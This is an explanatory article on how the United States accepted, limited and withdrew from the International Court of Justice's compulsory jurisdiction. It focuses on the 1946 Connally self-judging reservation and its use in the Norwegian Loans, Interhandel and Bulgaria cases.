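# The United States and the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, 1946 to 2026

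## How the International Court of Justice gets power over a state

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) is the principal court of the United Nations. It decides legal disputes between states and gives advisory opinions on legal questions from UN bodies. Its fifteen judges sit at The Hague in the Netherlands. The UN General Assembly and the Security Council elect them for nine-year terms. The Court began work in 1946 as the successor to the Permanent Court of International Justice, which had served the League of Nations. The International Criminal Court, also at The Hague, is a separate body that tries individuals for crimes.

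The Court can hear a case against a state only if that state has consented. Much of the law on the Court concerns how a state gives that consent, how far it may limit it and how it can withdraw it. The United States has done all three. In 1946 it agreed in advance to answer suits from any state that accepted the same duty. In 1985 it gave notice that it was ending that agreement, and in 2005 and 2018 it withdrew from narrower agreements after other governments had used them to sue it. Governments negotiating a treaty on artificial intelligence would face the same questions if they wanted a court to rule on breaches.

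### Who can sue

Article 34 of the Statute, the Court's founding text, allows only states to be parties to a case. The International Court of Justice (2019) reports in its handbook that private people write to it almost every day asking for a hearing, and that it refuses them all. The Court can hear a person's grievance only if a government adopts it as its own claim, as Mexico did in 2003 for Mexican nationals on death row in the United States.

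Every member of the UN is automatically a party to the Court's Statute. *Statute of the International Court of Justice*, an entry in the Dutch government's Verdragenbank treaty database, dates American participation from 24 October 1945. A state outside the UN can get access by filing a declaration with the Court, as Palestine did in July 2018, a few months before it sued the United States. Access gives a state the right to use the Court but does not expose it to suit. A Security Council recommendation to litigate does not expose it to suit either. In the *Corfu Channel* case, between the United Kingdom and Albania, the Court did not accept that such a recommendation could replace consent.

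### Four ways to consent

The simplest way is a special agreement. Two states that already have a dispute sign a treaty sending only that dispute to the Court, as Canada and the United States did in March 1979 over their maritime boundary in the Gulf of Maine. Both sides want a ruling, so they have little reason to fight about jurisdiction. The *Handbook on accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* (2014), by Switzerland, the Netherlands, Uruguay, the United Kingdom, Lithuania, Japan and Botswana, adds that such cases should raise few problems of compliance.

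A state can also consent after it has been sued. A government may file a case against a state that has not accepted the Court's jurisdiction and invite it to do so. The Court forwards the application to that state but can take no further action unless the state agrees. The Republic of the Congo filed against France in this way on 9 December 2002, and France agreed on 11 April 2003. The Court later described this as the first success under the present rule. The only other success by the end of 2018 was also in a case against France.

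Treaties provide a third kind of consent. A treaty on another subject, such as torture or trade, may contain a jurisdiction clause, which lets a party take disputes about that treaty to the Court. Negotiators sometimes put the clause in an optional protocol, a separate agreement that a state can join or leave while staying in the main treaty. The United States relied on two such protocols, attached to the Vienna conventions on diplomatic and consular relations, when it sued Iran in 1979 over the seizure of its embassy in Tehran. This kind of consent covers only a narrow subject, but a state gives it long before anyone knows which states will be involved in a case.

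The broadest consent is a declaration under Article 36(2) of the Statute, the optional clause. In the text that the International Court of Justice publishes, a state may declare at any time that it accepts the Court's jurisdiction in relation to every other state that accepts the same obligation, with no further agreement needed for each case. The acceptance extends to legal disputes about:

- the meaning of a treaty;
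- any question of international law;
- whether something happened that would breach an international obligation;
- what a state owes for a breach, and how much.

Very little in international law falls outside that list. Lawyers call the Court's jurisdiction "compulsory" when a state has consented to it in advance, by declaration or by treaty. The word can mislead, because the state was free not to consent. Once it has consented, it must answer a suit even if it would rather not. The Court has held that a state with a declaration must expect that another state may sue it on the very day that other state deposits its own declaration.

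Article 36(3) mentions only a few conditions that a state may attach to its declaration, such as a time limit, but states attach many more, and the Court lets them. Penny (2026), in *Compulsory in Name Only*, counted 74 declarations, of which 58 had at least one substantive reservation, that is, an exclusion of some class of disputes or opponents. In May 1994, for example, Canada excluded disputes about its conservation measures in a stretch of the north-west Atlantic, two days before a new law on fishing there took effect. In March 1995 Canadian officials boarded a Spanish trawler on the high seas and forced it into port. Spain sued under the optional clause, but the Court applied the reservation and never ruled on whether the boarding was lawful. The judges remarked that states sometimes make reservations precisely because they feel legally vulnerable, so the optional clause is least effective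 in disputes that an outsider might most want the Court to decide.

Sources conflict on how often states use each route. The handbook of the International Court of Justice attributes roughly a third of the 148 cases up to 2018 to each of special agreements, declarations and treaty clauses, but it lists only seventeen special agreements, about one case in nine. The seven governments' figures fit that list better. They attribute about 40% of cases to treaties, 30% to declarations and 15% to special agreements, and say that in about 10% the applicant hoped the defendant would consent after filing. On either count, most cases that go ahead rest on consent that the defendant gave before the suit.

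### Reciprocity

A declaration applies only between states that have both made one, and only where their acceptances overlap. Suppose state A accepts the Court's jurisdiction over everything except fisheries, and state B accepts it over everything. If A sues B over fishing, B can rely on A's exclusion even though B made none itself, and the Court must then decline to hear the case. If B sues A over fishing, A can invoke its own exclusion with the same result. Either state can sue the other over a land border, because neither has excluded borders.

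Time limits work in the same way. In an example from the Court's handbook, one state accepts only disputes arising after 1 February 2004 and another excludes events before 21 August 2008. Whichever state sues, the Court can hear only what came after the later date.

A state that makes a reservation to keep certain disputes out of the Court when others sue it also loses the power to bring such disputes against them. This loss may matter little to a state that expects to be a defendant more often than a claimant.

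Reciprocity has a limit that mattered a good deal to the United States. It covers the disputes a state has accepted but, as Penny explains, not the terms on which the state may change or end its declaration. If state A can withdraw immediately but state B has promised six months' notice, B must still give six months' notice in a dispute with A. Both declarations must have been in force and covered the dispute on the day the claimant filed. A state that withdraws after that day is still bound in that case, but not in cases filed after its withdrawal takes effect.

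### How a case runs

A case under a special agreement starts when one or both states lodge the agreement with the Court. Without a special agreement, the claimant starts the case by filing an application that names the defendant, describes the dispute and, as far as possible, states the basis for jurisdiction.

If the claimant fears damage before the judges can rule, it can ask at once for provisional measures, which are interim orders that protect the rights in dispute. The Court usually answers within three to four weeks, and once did so in 24 hours. It requires a risk of irreparable harm, urgency, a plausible claim, and a link between that claim and the order. It must also find that it has jurisdiction *prima facie*, or on a first look. A government that denies the Court's jurisdiction may therefore be subject to an order months before the judges settle the point. Article 41 of the Statute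 says only that the Court may "indicate" these measures, and the Court did not expressly hold that they bind until 2001, in a case that Germany brought against the United States. States do not always comply, and *World Court celebrates 80-year anniversary as the international legal framework is strained* (Quell, 2026) reported in April 2026 that Russia was still attacking Ukraine in violation of one such order.

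The defendant may next raise preliminary objections, which are arguments that the Court should not hear the case. It may say that the treaty has lapsed, that a reservation covers the dispute, or that the claimant skipped negotiations which the jurisdiction clause required. It must raise these objections within three months of the claimant's first full written pleading, the memorial. Argument on the merits then stops until the Court has ruled. The case ends if the judges uphold an objection to the whole claim, and argument on the merits resumes if they reject all the objections. The judges can also find that an objection is too closely tied to the facts to decide early, and decide it with the merits.

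Under Article 36(6), the Court decides whether it has jurisdiction if the parties disagree. Without that rule, a defendant could end any case by denying that it had consented. The rule is hard to reconcile with a declaration in which a state keeps part of that decision for itself, as the United States did for domestic matters in its 1946 declaration.

Defendants raised these objections in 47 cases between 1946 and 2018 and, by the Court's own count, succeeded in about two-thirds of them. Even a failed objection delayed the final decision by more than a year. In a book for its 75th anniversary, the International Court of Justice (2021) added that defendants had filed objections in more than a third of the previous decade's cases.

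The defendant replies on the merits with a counter-memorial, and the Court often allows each side to file one more written pleading. Hearings generally last two or three weeks. The judges then deliberate in secret, normally for three to nine months, and decide by majority, with the president breaking a tie. A case takes about four years on average from filing to final judgment.

A defendant cannot stop a case by staying away. Article 53 of its Statute lets the Court go on without the defendant if the judges are satisfied that they have jurisdiction and that the claim is well founded in fact and law. Iran stayed away throughout the Tehran embassy case, and the United States stayed away from the later stages of the case Nicaragua brought against it in 1984.

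### What a judgment does

A judgment is final and cannot be appealed. Under Article 59 it binds only the parties, and only in that case. Other governments and courts still cite the Court's reasoning as a guide to the law, so a ruling against one state can weaken the position of another that was not a party.

Article 94(1) of the UN Charter obliges each UN member to comply with the Court's decision in any case to which it is a party. If the losing state does not comply, Article 94(2) lets the other party go to the Security Council, which may recommend or decide on measures to give effect to the judgment. The Council does not have to act, and any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a resolution. The Court has no police or bailiffs, and whether a national court will enforce its judgments depends on national law.

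On 27 June 1986, the Court ruled that the United States had acted unlawfully in supporting an armed rebellion in Nicaragua. On 17 October, Nicaragua asked the UN Security Council for an emergency meeting under Article 94 of the Charter (Astorga, 1986, *Letter dated 17 October 1986 from the Permanent Representative of Nicaragua*). According to the Council's record, the American delegate replied that nothing in the Charter could create consent to jurisdiction where none existed. On 28 October, eleven members voted for a draft resolution that called for "full and immediate compliance", three abstained, and the United States vetoed it, according to the United Nations table of that year's meetings. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes, chiefly those under its chapter on peaceful settlement, but Article 94 is in a different chapter.

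The American argument is hard to reconcile with Article 36(6), which gives the Court the power to settle disputes over its own jurisdiction. The Court had already rejected the objection to its jurisdiction, and that power would mean little if a losing state could reopen the question in the Security Council. The American veto decided the outcome in the Council regardless of the argument's merits. Under Article 94(2), a state that wins a case against a permanent member can obtain a public debate and a recorded vote, but the member can veto enforcement.

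Most losing states are not in that position, and the seven governments write in their handbook that states usually make every effort to comply. However, they wrote the handbook to persuade more states to accept the Court's jurisdiction, and it gives no figures on compliance.

The United States has used three of the four routes to consent, all except consent after filing, and has wholly or partly withdrawn from two of those three.

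| Date | Step | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| August 1946 | Declaration under the optional clause, with reservations | General acceptance |
| June 1957 | Treaty of Amity with Iran, containing a jurisdiction clause, enters into force | Acceptance for disputes about that treaty |
| November 1969 | Ratifies the optional protocol on consular relations | Acceptance for consular disputes |
| November 1972 | Ratifies the optional protocol on diplomatic relations | Acceptance for diplomatic disputes |
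| March 1979 | Special agreement with Canada on the Gulf of Maine | Acceptance for one case |
| April 1984 | Notice excluding Central American disputes, three days before Nicaragua sues | Attempted partial exit |
| October 1985 | Notice ending the 1946 declaration | Exit from general acceptance, effective April 1986 |
| March 2005 | Withdraws from the consular protocol | Exit |
| October 2018 | Withdraws from the diplomatic protocol | Exit |
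| October 2018 | Announces the end of the Treaty of Amity with Iran | Exit, effective a year later |

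## The 1946 declaration and its three reservations

On 28 July 1945, the day the US Senate approved the UN Charter, Senator Wayne Morse of Oregon introduced a resolution asking it to approve a declaration under the optional clause as well. A subcommittee of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee heard witnesses on a revised text, Senate Resolution 196, on 11, 12 and 15 July 1946, and the committee published their testimony as *Compulsory Jurisdiction, International Court of Justice* (1946). The full committee unanimously recommended the resolution in *International Court of Justice* (Thomas, 1946), a report that Senator Elbert Thomas of Utah submitted on 25 July.

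The committee's text excluded disputes that the parties had agreed to send to another tribunal and disputes about matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of the United States". At the hearings, Senator Warren Austin of Vermont had suggested adding words that would let the United States itself decide which matters were domestic. Morse replied that he would accept them, but he later told the Senate that this was a first reaction and that study had changed his mind. Lawson (1952), in *The Problem of the Compulsory Jurisdiction of the World Court*, records that Austin's suggestion failed in both the subcommittee and the full committee.

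The committee gave its reasons in its report, which *World Rule of Law* (McClure, 1960) quotes at length. The committee reasoned that international law by definition governs relations between states and so does not cover domestic matters. But it held that the Court should decide which matters are domestic, because a state that could decide this alone could block any case by calling it domestic. It concluded that a self-judging clause would tend to defeat the purpose of making a declaration.

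Tom Connally of Texas, who chaired the committee, nevertheless proposed such a clause on the Senate floor on 1 August. His amendment added six words, "as determined by the United States", after the exclusion of domestic matters. They became eight when the final declaration gave the country's full name. The Senate voted on 2 August, and the Congressional Record (1946), the official transcript of its debates, has these figures:

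| Vote on 2 August 1946 | For | Against | Not voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connally amendment | 51 | 12 | 33 |
| Millikin amendment, on sources of law | 11 | 49 | 36 |
| Resolution as amended | 60 | 2 | 34 |

*The United States Accepts Compulsory Jurisdiction* (Wilcox, 1946) gives the final vote on the resolution as 62 to 2, but the roll call in the Congressional Record lists 60 names in favor. Either count is well above the two-thirds the resolution needed. By Wilcox's count, eight of the fifteen original sponsors had voted for Connally's amendment and four against it.

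President Harry Truman's declaration is dated 14 August 1946. Herschel Johnson, the acting American representative on the Security Council, deposited it with the UN Secretary-General on 26 August.

### What the declaration covered

The declaration accepted the Court's jurisdiction over all four classes of legal dispute listed in Article 36(2). It applied only to disputes "hereafter arising", so no government could use it to bring an earlier dispute before the Court. Three reservations followed, then a clause on how long the acceptance would last.

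The first reservation excluded disputes that the parties entrusted to other tribunals under existing or future agreements. Its wording closely follows Article 95 of the UN Charter, which preserves members' freedom to use other courts. For example, if the United States and another country had agreed to send a set of claims to an arbitration commission, neither could bypass the commission by suing in the International Court.

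The second was the exclusion of domestic matters, with Connally's words attached.

The third, the Vandenberg reservation, is named after Senator Arthur Vandenberg of Michigan, who proposed it on the Senate floor. It excluded disputes arising under a multilateral treaty unless "all parties to the treaty affected by the decision" were also parties to the case or the United States specially agreed to jurisdiction. The idea came from John Foster Dulles, a lawyer and later secretary of state, who had sent the committee a memorandum on 10 July. Dulles favored accepting the Court's jurisdiction but thought it would be reckless to move too fast before the Court had won the world's confidence.

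The apparent aim was to keep the United States from being the only one bound. If several countries were in dispute with it over the same treaty, and one of them sued and won, the United States would have to comply with the judgment, while the countries outside the case would not be bound by it. Article 63 of the Court's Statute already partly addressed this problem. It requires the Court to notify every party to a treaty whose meaning is at issue, and any that joins the case is bound by the Court's reading. A party that stays out is not bound, however, whereas the reservation required the affected parties to be in the case.

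It is hard to tell from the text which parties had to take part. If "affected" describes the parties, only the states affected by a ruling must take part, but if it describes the treaty, every party must. The UN had 51 original members, so on the second reading a suit under the Charter could hardly ever proceed without American agreement. Preuss (1946), in *The International Court of Justice, the Senate, and Matters of Domestic Jurisdiction*, found little intelligible meaning in the language Dulles had suggested and doubted that the committee had turned it into a workable legal text. Lawson also thought the reservation far from clear. The senators accepted it on 1 August without debate or objection, and forty years later it kept Nicaragua's claims under the UN Charter out of the Court's judgment.

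The final clause kept the declaration in force for five years, until August 1951, and after that until six months after the United States gave notice to end it. The American Bar Association had recommended the same periods. In the debate, one senator cited the limited term as a safeguard for the United States if the Court turned out badly. The notice period protected other states from a sudden withdrawal. The clause did not say whether the United States could change the declaration's terms without ending it, and the parties argued over this omission in 1984.

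### Why "domestic jurisdiction" alone left the decision to the Court

A matter is within a state's domestic jurisdiction if international law leaves the state free to handle it as it likes. This depends on the state's obligations, not on the subject. George Finch, an international lawyer who testified at the hearings, used immigration as an example. A country may decide for itself whom to admit, but once it signs a treaty on immigration, the matters covered by that treaty are no longer within its domestic jurisdiction.

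A dispute is domestic if no treaty or rule of customary law (law that grows out of the accepted practice of states) limits what the state may do. Whether such a limit exists is a question of international law, and Article 36(6) leaves it to the Court. If a foreign government had sued over American immigration quotas under the committee's text, the United States would have objected that quotas were domestic. The judges would then have looked for an obligation that limited the quotas, and if they found none, the case would have failed. With Connally's words in place, the United States could decide the question itself, and on the face of the text the judges had nothing left to examine.

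Eight other countries, including Britain and Canada, had excluded domestic matters from their declarations, but according to McClure, none had expressly kept the right to decide what was domestic. The usual formula excluded questions that "by international law" fell exclusively within a state's jurisdiction, which plainly made the test a legal one. Morse's first resolution used this formula, but the revised version referred instead to matters "essentially" within domestic jurisdiction, to match Article 2(7) of the UN Charter, which bars the UN from intervening in such matters. Preuss objected that this replaced a precise phrase with a vague one unknown to international law.

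Finch had suggested at the hearings that the committee's text, without the extra words, left the decision to the United States, although McClure was confident that no one ever had. Finch believed that the drafters had dropped "by international law" on purpose, so that each country could decide for itself. Few others read it that way. Helen Dwight Reid, another international lawyer, told the senators that the clear intention was for the Court to decide, and Charles Fahy, the State Department's legal adviser, testified that the Court determines its own jurisdiction in any case before it. The committee heard Finch and still wrote in its report that the Court would decide, which is the best evidence of what its text meant.

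### The case for the amendment

Connally's main argument was that the Court might treat matters he considered domestic as international. He told the Senate that other nations envied the United States and were attracted by its treasury and its shores. He argued that the judges might call immigration international because a migrant leaves one country for another, and a country unhappy with its quota could then sue for discrimination. They might also claim jurisdiction over tariffs. They might compare the Panama Canal to the Dardanelles, the Turkish strait used by the shipping of many nations, and treat its navigation as an international matter. Connally did not want a court with fourteen foreign judges out of fifteen to decide these questions.

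His three examples are not equally good. Immigration and tariffs are domestic matters until a state makes a treaty about them, and a ruling that said so would have helped the United States. Preuss quoted the international lawyer Hersch Lauterpacht, who had argued that a court would always dismiss a claim against a country's control of immigration, and that its judgment would carry more authority than the country's own assertion. The canal is a much weaker example, because the United States held the Canal Zone under a 1903 treaty with Panama. *An Alternative to the Connally Reservation* (LeGro, 1971) points out that the United States had made many agreements in all three areas and could have used the Court to enforce them.

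Other supporters had different reasons. Chapman Revercomb of West Virginia worried that the Senate might lack the power to let a court abroad interpret treaties, because the Constitution gives American courts power over cases arising under them. He hoped the amendment would preserve the role of American judges. Connally assured him that it would, and added that American courts could not try cases between the United States and foreign nations anyway. Homer Ferguson of Michigan thought the amendment changed nothing. He argued that domestic matters had never been within the Court's power, so the Senate was only making that clear. Ferguson overlooked the difference between excluding a class of disputes and deciding which disputes belong to it, as Claude Pepper of Florida told him several times.

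Connally answered the charge that the United States would abuse the clause by saying that the country had never dealt with others by pretext or subterfuge. Morse, who opposed the clause, also thought that an American government would not dare to call a plainly international dispute domestic. But if the clause was harmless only because the United States would never misuse it, other governments had to rely on American good faith.

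Preuss traced these fears through fights over arbitration that predated the Court. In 1897 the Senate amended a treaty with Britain to exclude any difference that, in either country's own judgment, materially affected its foreign or domestic policy. In 1920 a proposed reservation to the Covenant of the League of Nations claimed for the United States the exclusive right to decide which questions were domestic, and listed immigration and the tariff among them. Neither formula took effect, because the Senate rejected both treaties, but Connally's amendment put the idea into a binding American commitment.

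### The case against it

Pepper relied on the principle that no one may be the judge of their own case. Under the amendment, he said, the United States could wait until the Court was about to rule against it on a treaty, make up an excuse about domestic affairs and end the case. He would rather have had the United States stay out of compulsory jurisdiction altogether than join on those terms. He also said that no other country had attached any reservation to its acceptance. That was wrong, since others had excluded domestic matters, but none had reserved the right to decide for itself which matters were domestic.

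He also argued that the amendment conflicted with Article 36(6) and so had no legal force. Morse disagreed, telling the Senate that a state free to accept none of the Court's jurisdiction could accept 15, 50 or 75 percent of it, on whatever conditions it liked. Scholars were also divided. Preuss thought the clause was inconsistent with the Statute, but according to Lawson, Manley Hudson, an American who had sat on the Permanent Court, was less inclined to challenge its legality.

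Morse's own objections were more practical. He called the amendment a political veto over judicial questions and expected other countries to copy it. He explained that, because of reciprocity, a country in dispute with the United States could also invoke the American clause without adopting one of its own, and declare the matter domestic. Preuss had given the subcommittee the example of Mexico, which had refused to arbitrate American claims over its seizure of foreign oil holdings on the ground that the policy was its own affair. With a self-judging clause in the American declaration, Mexico could do the same at the Court. Preuss reminded the senators that the United States had brought many more claims than it had faced. He said the clause amounted to "taking away with one hand what we purport to be giving with the other".

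The objection based on reciprocity is the strongest, because it holds even if the United States never abuses the clause. The senators knew of it when they voted, because Thomas had read them the committee report's passage on reciprocity.

Senators on both sides assumed that the United States could refuse to obey a judgment it thought beyond the Court's power, but they disagreed about when to say so. Pepper and Morse wanted to trust the Court and, if it overstepped, rely on the American veto in the Security Council. Vandenberg thought it more honest to announce the American position in advance. Eugene Millikin of Colorado warned that a political veto of a judgment would destroy the Court. Morse replied that the Council would merely have reversed the judgment, since it would have to consider whether the Court had jurisdiction before enforcing anything. The American delegate made a similar argument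 over Nicaragua in October 1986.

Millikin proposed a further amendment, also based on a suggestion by Dulles. It would have excluded any dispute in which the necessary law was not in a treaty the United States had joined, unless the United States had agreed to the applicable principles beforehand. Millikin said that the country should not enter a game in which the referee made up the rules. The amendment would have removed most customary law from the Court's reach in American cases, and Morse said he would prefer no resolution at all. Walter George of Georgia, who supported Connally's amendment, answered that international law could grow only through precedents, and that this carried some risk. Connally also opposed Millikin's amendment, which lost heavily. The majority was willing to let foreign judges develop the law as long as the United States could keep a case from them by calling it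 domestic.

LeGro suggests that the opponents had concluded the resolution would probably fail without Connally's words. Morse said he hoped the Senate would pass the resolution even with them. Eleven of the twelve senators who had voted against the amendment, including Pepper, then voted for the amended resolution, and the twelfth, William Fulbright of Arkansas, was absent. With 62 senators voting, 21 could have blocked the resolution, and the amendment had 51 supporters. The Senate never voted on the resolution without the amendment, so it is unknown how many of those 51 would have insisted on it. Austin voted for the amendment but said he would rather see the resolution without it.

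The words "as determined by the United States of America" also left open who would decide. McClure asked whether it would be the president, Congress or the Supreme Court, and which view would prevail if the State and Justice Departments disagreed. Preuss assumed the president alone would decide.

Senator Hubert Humphrey of Minnesota introduced a resolution in March 1959 to remove the words. President Dwight Eisenhower, Vice President Richard Nixon, the State and Justice Departments and the American Bar Association supported him. Opponents, among them the Daughters of the American Revolution and the Veterans of Foreign Wars, again raised immigration, tariffs and the Panama Canal, and some added private property and the naval base at Guantánamo. The Foreign Relations Committee collected more than 500 pages of testimony and statements but never sent the resolution back to the Senate.

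## How the self-judging clause worked in court

Between 1956 and 1959, three governments told the Court that the cases against them concerned domestic matters and that they had the right to decide this themselves. Norway relied on a French self-judging clause and won a judgment on that ground. The United States relied on its own clause, but the Court avoided ruling on it. Bulgaria relied on the American clause, and the United States dropped its suit before the Court could rule on the question.

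### France's clause defeats a French claim

Between 1885 and 1909, Norway and two Norwegian state banks sold bonds abroad, many of them to French investors. France maintained that the bonds promised payment in gold. Norway stopped exchanging its banknotes for gold in 1914, resumed twice, and stopped again in 1931. A 1923 law also let debtors postpone payment to creditors who insisted on gold. France first protested in 1925. For the next thirty years, Norway answered that Norwegian law governed the contracts and that the bondholders should sue in Norwegian courts, which they did not do. In July 1955 France took the dispute to the International Court of Justice, where it became the *Case of Certain Norwegian Loans (France v. Norway)* (1957).

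Norway's declaration did not exclude domestic matters. France's declaration of 1949 did, and it let France decide which matters were domestic by adding the words "as understood by the Government of the French Republic". Norway mainly argued that the bonds raised no question of international law. It said it would rely on the French exclusion if any doubt remained, because reciprocity required it to accept the Court's jurisdiction only as far as France had.

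On 6 July 1957 the judges dismissed the case by twelve votes to three, on Norway's second argument alone. They took the narrower French declaration as the limit of what both states had accepted, and held that Norway could exclude any dispute it understood to be domestic, without examining whether that understanding was correct. France argued that a 1907 convention on contract debts, which both states had signed, showed that such debts were an international matter. The judges replied that the convention only stopped governments from using force before they had tried arbitration, and that Norway could still use the French clause.

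The judges also left open whether a self-judging clause is compatible with Article 36(6), under which the Court settles disputes about its own jurisdiction. Neither side had questioned the clause, and France was badly placed to challenge a clause it wanted to keep. The Court therefore applied the clause "as it stands" and said it was not prejudging its validity.

Lauterpacht thought that France should have lost even if its declaration had been valid, because the bondholders had not first sued in Norway (*Separate Opinion of Judge Sir Hersch Lauterpacht*, 1957). A claimant can fix that problem by going to the local courts and then returning, but France could do nothing about Norway's determination except change its own declaration for future cases. It did so on 10 July 1959 (*World Law*, *Duke Law Journal*, 1960). The new text excluded questions that fell exclusively within domestic jurisdiction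 "by international law", so the judges would again decide which questions those were.

### The United States invokes its own clause

In 1942 the United States seized nearly all the shares of General Aniline and Film, an American company, under the Trading with the Enemy Act because it believed that the German chemical firm I.G. Farben owned or controlled them. A Swiss holding company, Interhandel, claimed the shares and said it had cut its ties with Farben in 1940. In January 1948 a Swiss review authority lifted a freeze on Interhandel's assets in Switzerland, and the Swiss government asked Washington to return the shares. Washington refused. Interhandel sued in American courts that October, but nine years later its suit had made little progress.

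Switzerland applied to the Court in October 1957. The Court's *Interhandel (Switzerland v. United States of America)* (1959) prints the American objections in full, and its summary of the judgment, *Interhandel Case (Preliminary Objections)* (1959), gives the votes.

| American objection | Result | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| The dispute arose before the American declaration took effect in August 1946 | Rejected | 10 to 5 |
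| The dispute arose before the declaration bound the United States toward Switzerland in July 1948 | Rejected | Unanimous |
| Interhandel had not finished its case in the American courts | Upheld | 9 to 6 |
| The United States had determined that the sale of the shares was a domestic matter | Not decided | 10 to 5 |
| Under international law, the seizure and retention of the shares were domestic matters | Rejected | 14 to 1 |

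The United States used the self-judging clause only for the sale of the shares. It asked the judges to apply international law to the seizure, and almost all of them ruled against it. They reasoned that the dispute was about whether the shares belonged to an enemy or a neutral, and that international law governed that question.

Loftus Becker, the State Department's legal adviser, told the Court that the self-judging objection was "somewhat moot" because American law forbade the government to sell the shares while Interhandel's suit was pending, but he maintained the objection. Twelve days after Switzerland filed its case, the US Supreme Court had reinstated Interhandel's suit, so the company could still seek a remedy in American courts. The International Court dismissed the Swiss case for that reason and held that it did not need to rule on the self-judging objection at that stage.

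Becker presented the limited use of the clause as a sign of restraint. Lauterpacht (1959), in *Dissenting Opinion of Sir Hersch Lauterpacht*, doubted that the limit made much difference, because Switzerland wanted the shares themselves and the control over the company that came with them. If the United States could sell the shares whatever the Court decided, a sale would make it impossible to return them and leave Switzerland at best with compensation, which it had not requested.

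Switzerland had challenged the clause's validity, so the judges could not say, as they had two years earlier, that both sides accepted it. They left that question open by deciding the case on the local remedies rule.

### Bulgaria invokes the American clause

On 27 July 1955 an Israeli El Al airliner strayed into Bulgarian airspace. Two Bulgarian fighters shot it down near the Greek border, killing everyone aboard, including nine Americans. Eight days later Bulgaria admitted that its air defenses had acted with "a certain haste". It promised to punish those responsible, prevent a recurrence and compensate the families.

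In August 1956 the United States claimed $257,875 from Bulgaria. A year later Bulgaria denied responsibility, blamed the airline and offered each family 56,000 leva, about $8,300, as a gesture. For the nine Americans, that would have totaled about $75,000. The United States rejected this gesture and filed suit on 28 October 1957, seeking compensation and an impartial ruling on what a state may do to a civil aircraft that crosses its border. Its lawyers were invoking the self-judging clause against Switzerland that same month.

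Bulgaria filed four preliminary objections in September 1959. The most threatening, which did not involve the self-judging clause, was that Bulgaria's 1921 acceptance of the Permanent Court's jurisdiction had lapsed when that court closed in 1946. The judges had already accepted this argument in May 1959, when they dismissed Israel's suit over the same aircraft. The United States asked them to reconsider.

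In its second objection, Bulgaria relied on reciprocity to invoke the American clause and determined that the shooting was a domestic matter. Gross (1962), in *Bulgaria Invokes the Connally Amendment*, translates a passage in which Bulgaria argued that the United States could not waive the clause for a single case, because it would then keep the benefit whenever it was the defendant and avoid the drawbacks whenever it was the claimant.

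The United States did not try to waive the self-judging clause. In its reply of February 1960, which appears in the International Court of Justice's *Observations of U.S.A*, it accepted that Bulgaria could use the clause but argued that Bulgaria had gone beyond the clause's limits. It argued that no government could arbitrarily and in bad faith declare a plainly international matter domestic. The American lawyers quoted Connally's assurance to the Senate that the United States would never use a subterfuge to block a judgment. They added that the United States had shown restraint in Interhandel, and that the Court should give great weight to how a state applies its own reservation.

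The Americans also argued that Bulgaria could not call the matter domestic after corresponding with Washington about the aircraft for two years and promising another government punishment, prevention and compensation. When Bulgaria cited its national security, the Americans replied that it had offered no facts to show that an unarmed airliner threatened it, and that even a real threat would not automatically make the dispute domestic.

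The argument was strong on the facts, because the killing of foreign passengers on a foreign airliner was plainly not a domestic matter. But only the Court could decide whether Bulgaria's determination was arbitrary, and in Interhandel the United States had told the same judges that no tribunal could review determinations made by the United States.

The hearing was due to open on 1 June 1960. On 13 May Eric Hager, who had succeeded Becker as legal adviser, asked the registrar to discontinue the case, in a letter printed in the International Court of Justice's *Correspondence (United States of America v. Bulgaria)*. Hager acknowledged that the February argument depended on the Court having the power to decide whether a determination was arbitrary. After studying the history of the clause and the American position in Interhandel, the government had concluded that the Court had no such power.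 A determination was "an absolute bar to jurisdiction irrespective of the propriety or arbitrariness of the determination". Hager wrote that the United States had a policy of not making arbitrary determinations, but that this did not change the clause's legal scope. Under the rule in Norwegian Loans, Bulgaria had the same rights.

Bulgaria did not object, and on 30 May the Court removed the case from its list. The judges never heard argument on whether Bulgaria owed anything for the nine deaths.

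Even without the clause, the families might not have won a judgment, because after Israel's defeat the American suit would probably have failed on the 1921 declaration. But Hager did not rely on that difficulty. The United States could have withdrawn without conceding anything about the clause, or gone to the hearing and let the judges decide. It most likely conceded so much because, if the Court could review Bulgaria's good faith in invoking the clause, it could also review American good faith in a later case like Interhandel. By conceding, the government gave up a claim of a quarter of a million dollars but kept its own ability to invoke the clause without review by the Court.

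In 1946 Wilcox defended the clause partly by arguing that the United States, long an important claimant, could now sue any other state with a declaration. Gross quotes this prediction alongside what he calls the "boomerang effect". Hager reads the clause as allowing any state that the United States sued under its declaration to end the case by stating that the matter was domestic.

### Was the clause valid at all?

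In Norwegian Loans, Lauterpacht argued that a self-judging clause was invalid and made the whole declaration invalid. He applied this argument to the United States declaration in Interhandel.

Lauterpacht began with Article 36(6) of the Statute. He argued that the Court can act only as the Statute allows, so it cannot apply a condition that lets one party decide whether the Court has jurisdiction, just as it could not accept a declaration that required it to sit in secret or rule unanimously. He agreed with Morse that a state could exclude almost all disputes, but held that the Court must still decide whether a given dispute was among the few that remained.

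One answer to this was that the Court does decide, since the judges dismiss the case once the defendant has made its determination. Lauterpacht called that a verbal argument, because the defendant would have made the decision and the judges would only be registering it.

Lauterpacht's other ground came from contract law. Someone who promises to repay a loan only if he decides that he owes the money has promised nothing, and Lauterpacht cited French and American authorities who treat such agreements as void. He did not accept that the clause left a real obligation in place for disputes that were not domestic, because a government can plausibly call nearly any dispute domestic when governments mostly act on their own territory and under their own laws. In 1955 Argentina had cited Britain's exclusion of domestic questions as one reason for refusing to let the Court decide who owned parts of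 Antarctica.

Even if the self-judging words were invalid, the judges might have been able to strike them out and enforce the rest of the declaration. Courts do this with contracts, but only if the invalid term was not essential to the bargain. Lauterpacht thought the term was essential to the United States. He cited the Senate's large majority for Connally's words and, like Preuss before him, traced the country's insistence on making the final decision itself back to 1897. If the words could not be removed, the declaration was void, which meant that the United States had never joined the optional clause system and could neither sue nor be sued under it.

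The majority in Norwegian Loans avoided deciding whether the clause was valid because both parties accepted it. Their agreement may be enough to decide a case between two willing states, but it is a weak answer to an objection based on the Statute. Lauterpacht held that the judges had to examine a declaration's validity even if neither party raised it, because the parties cannot give the Court a power that its Statute withholds. The majority's reasoning was also no help in Interhandel, where Switzerland contested the clause.

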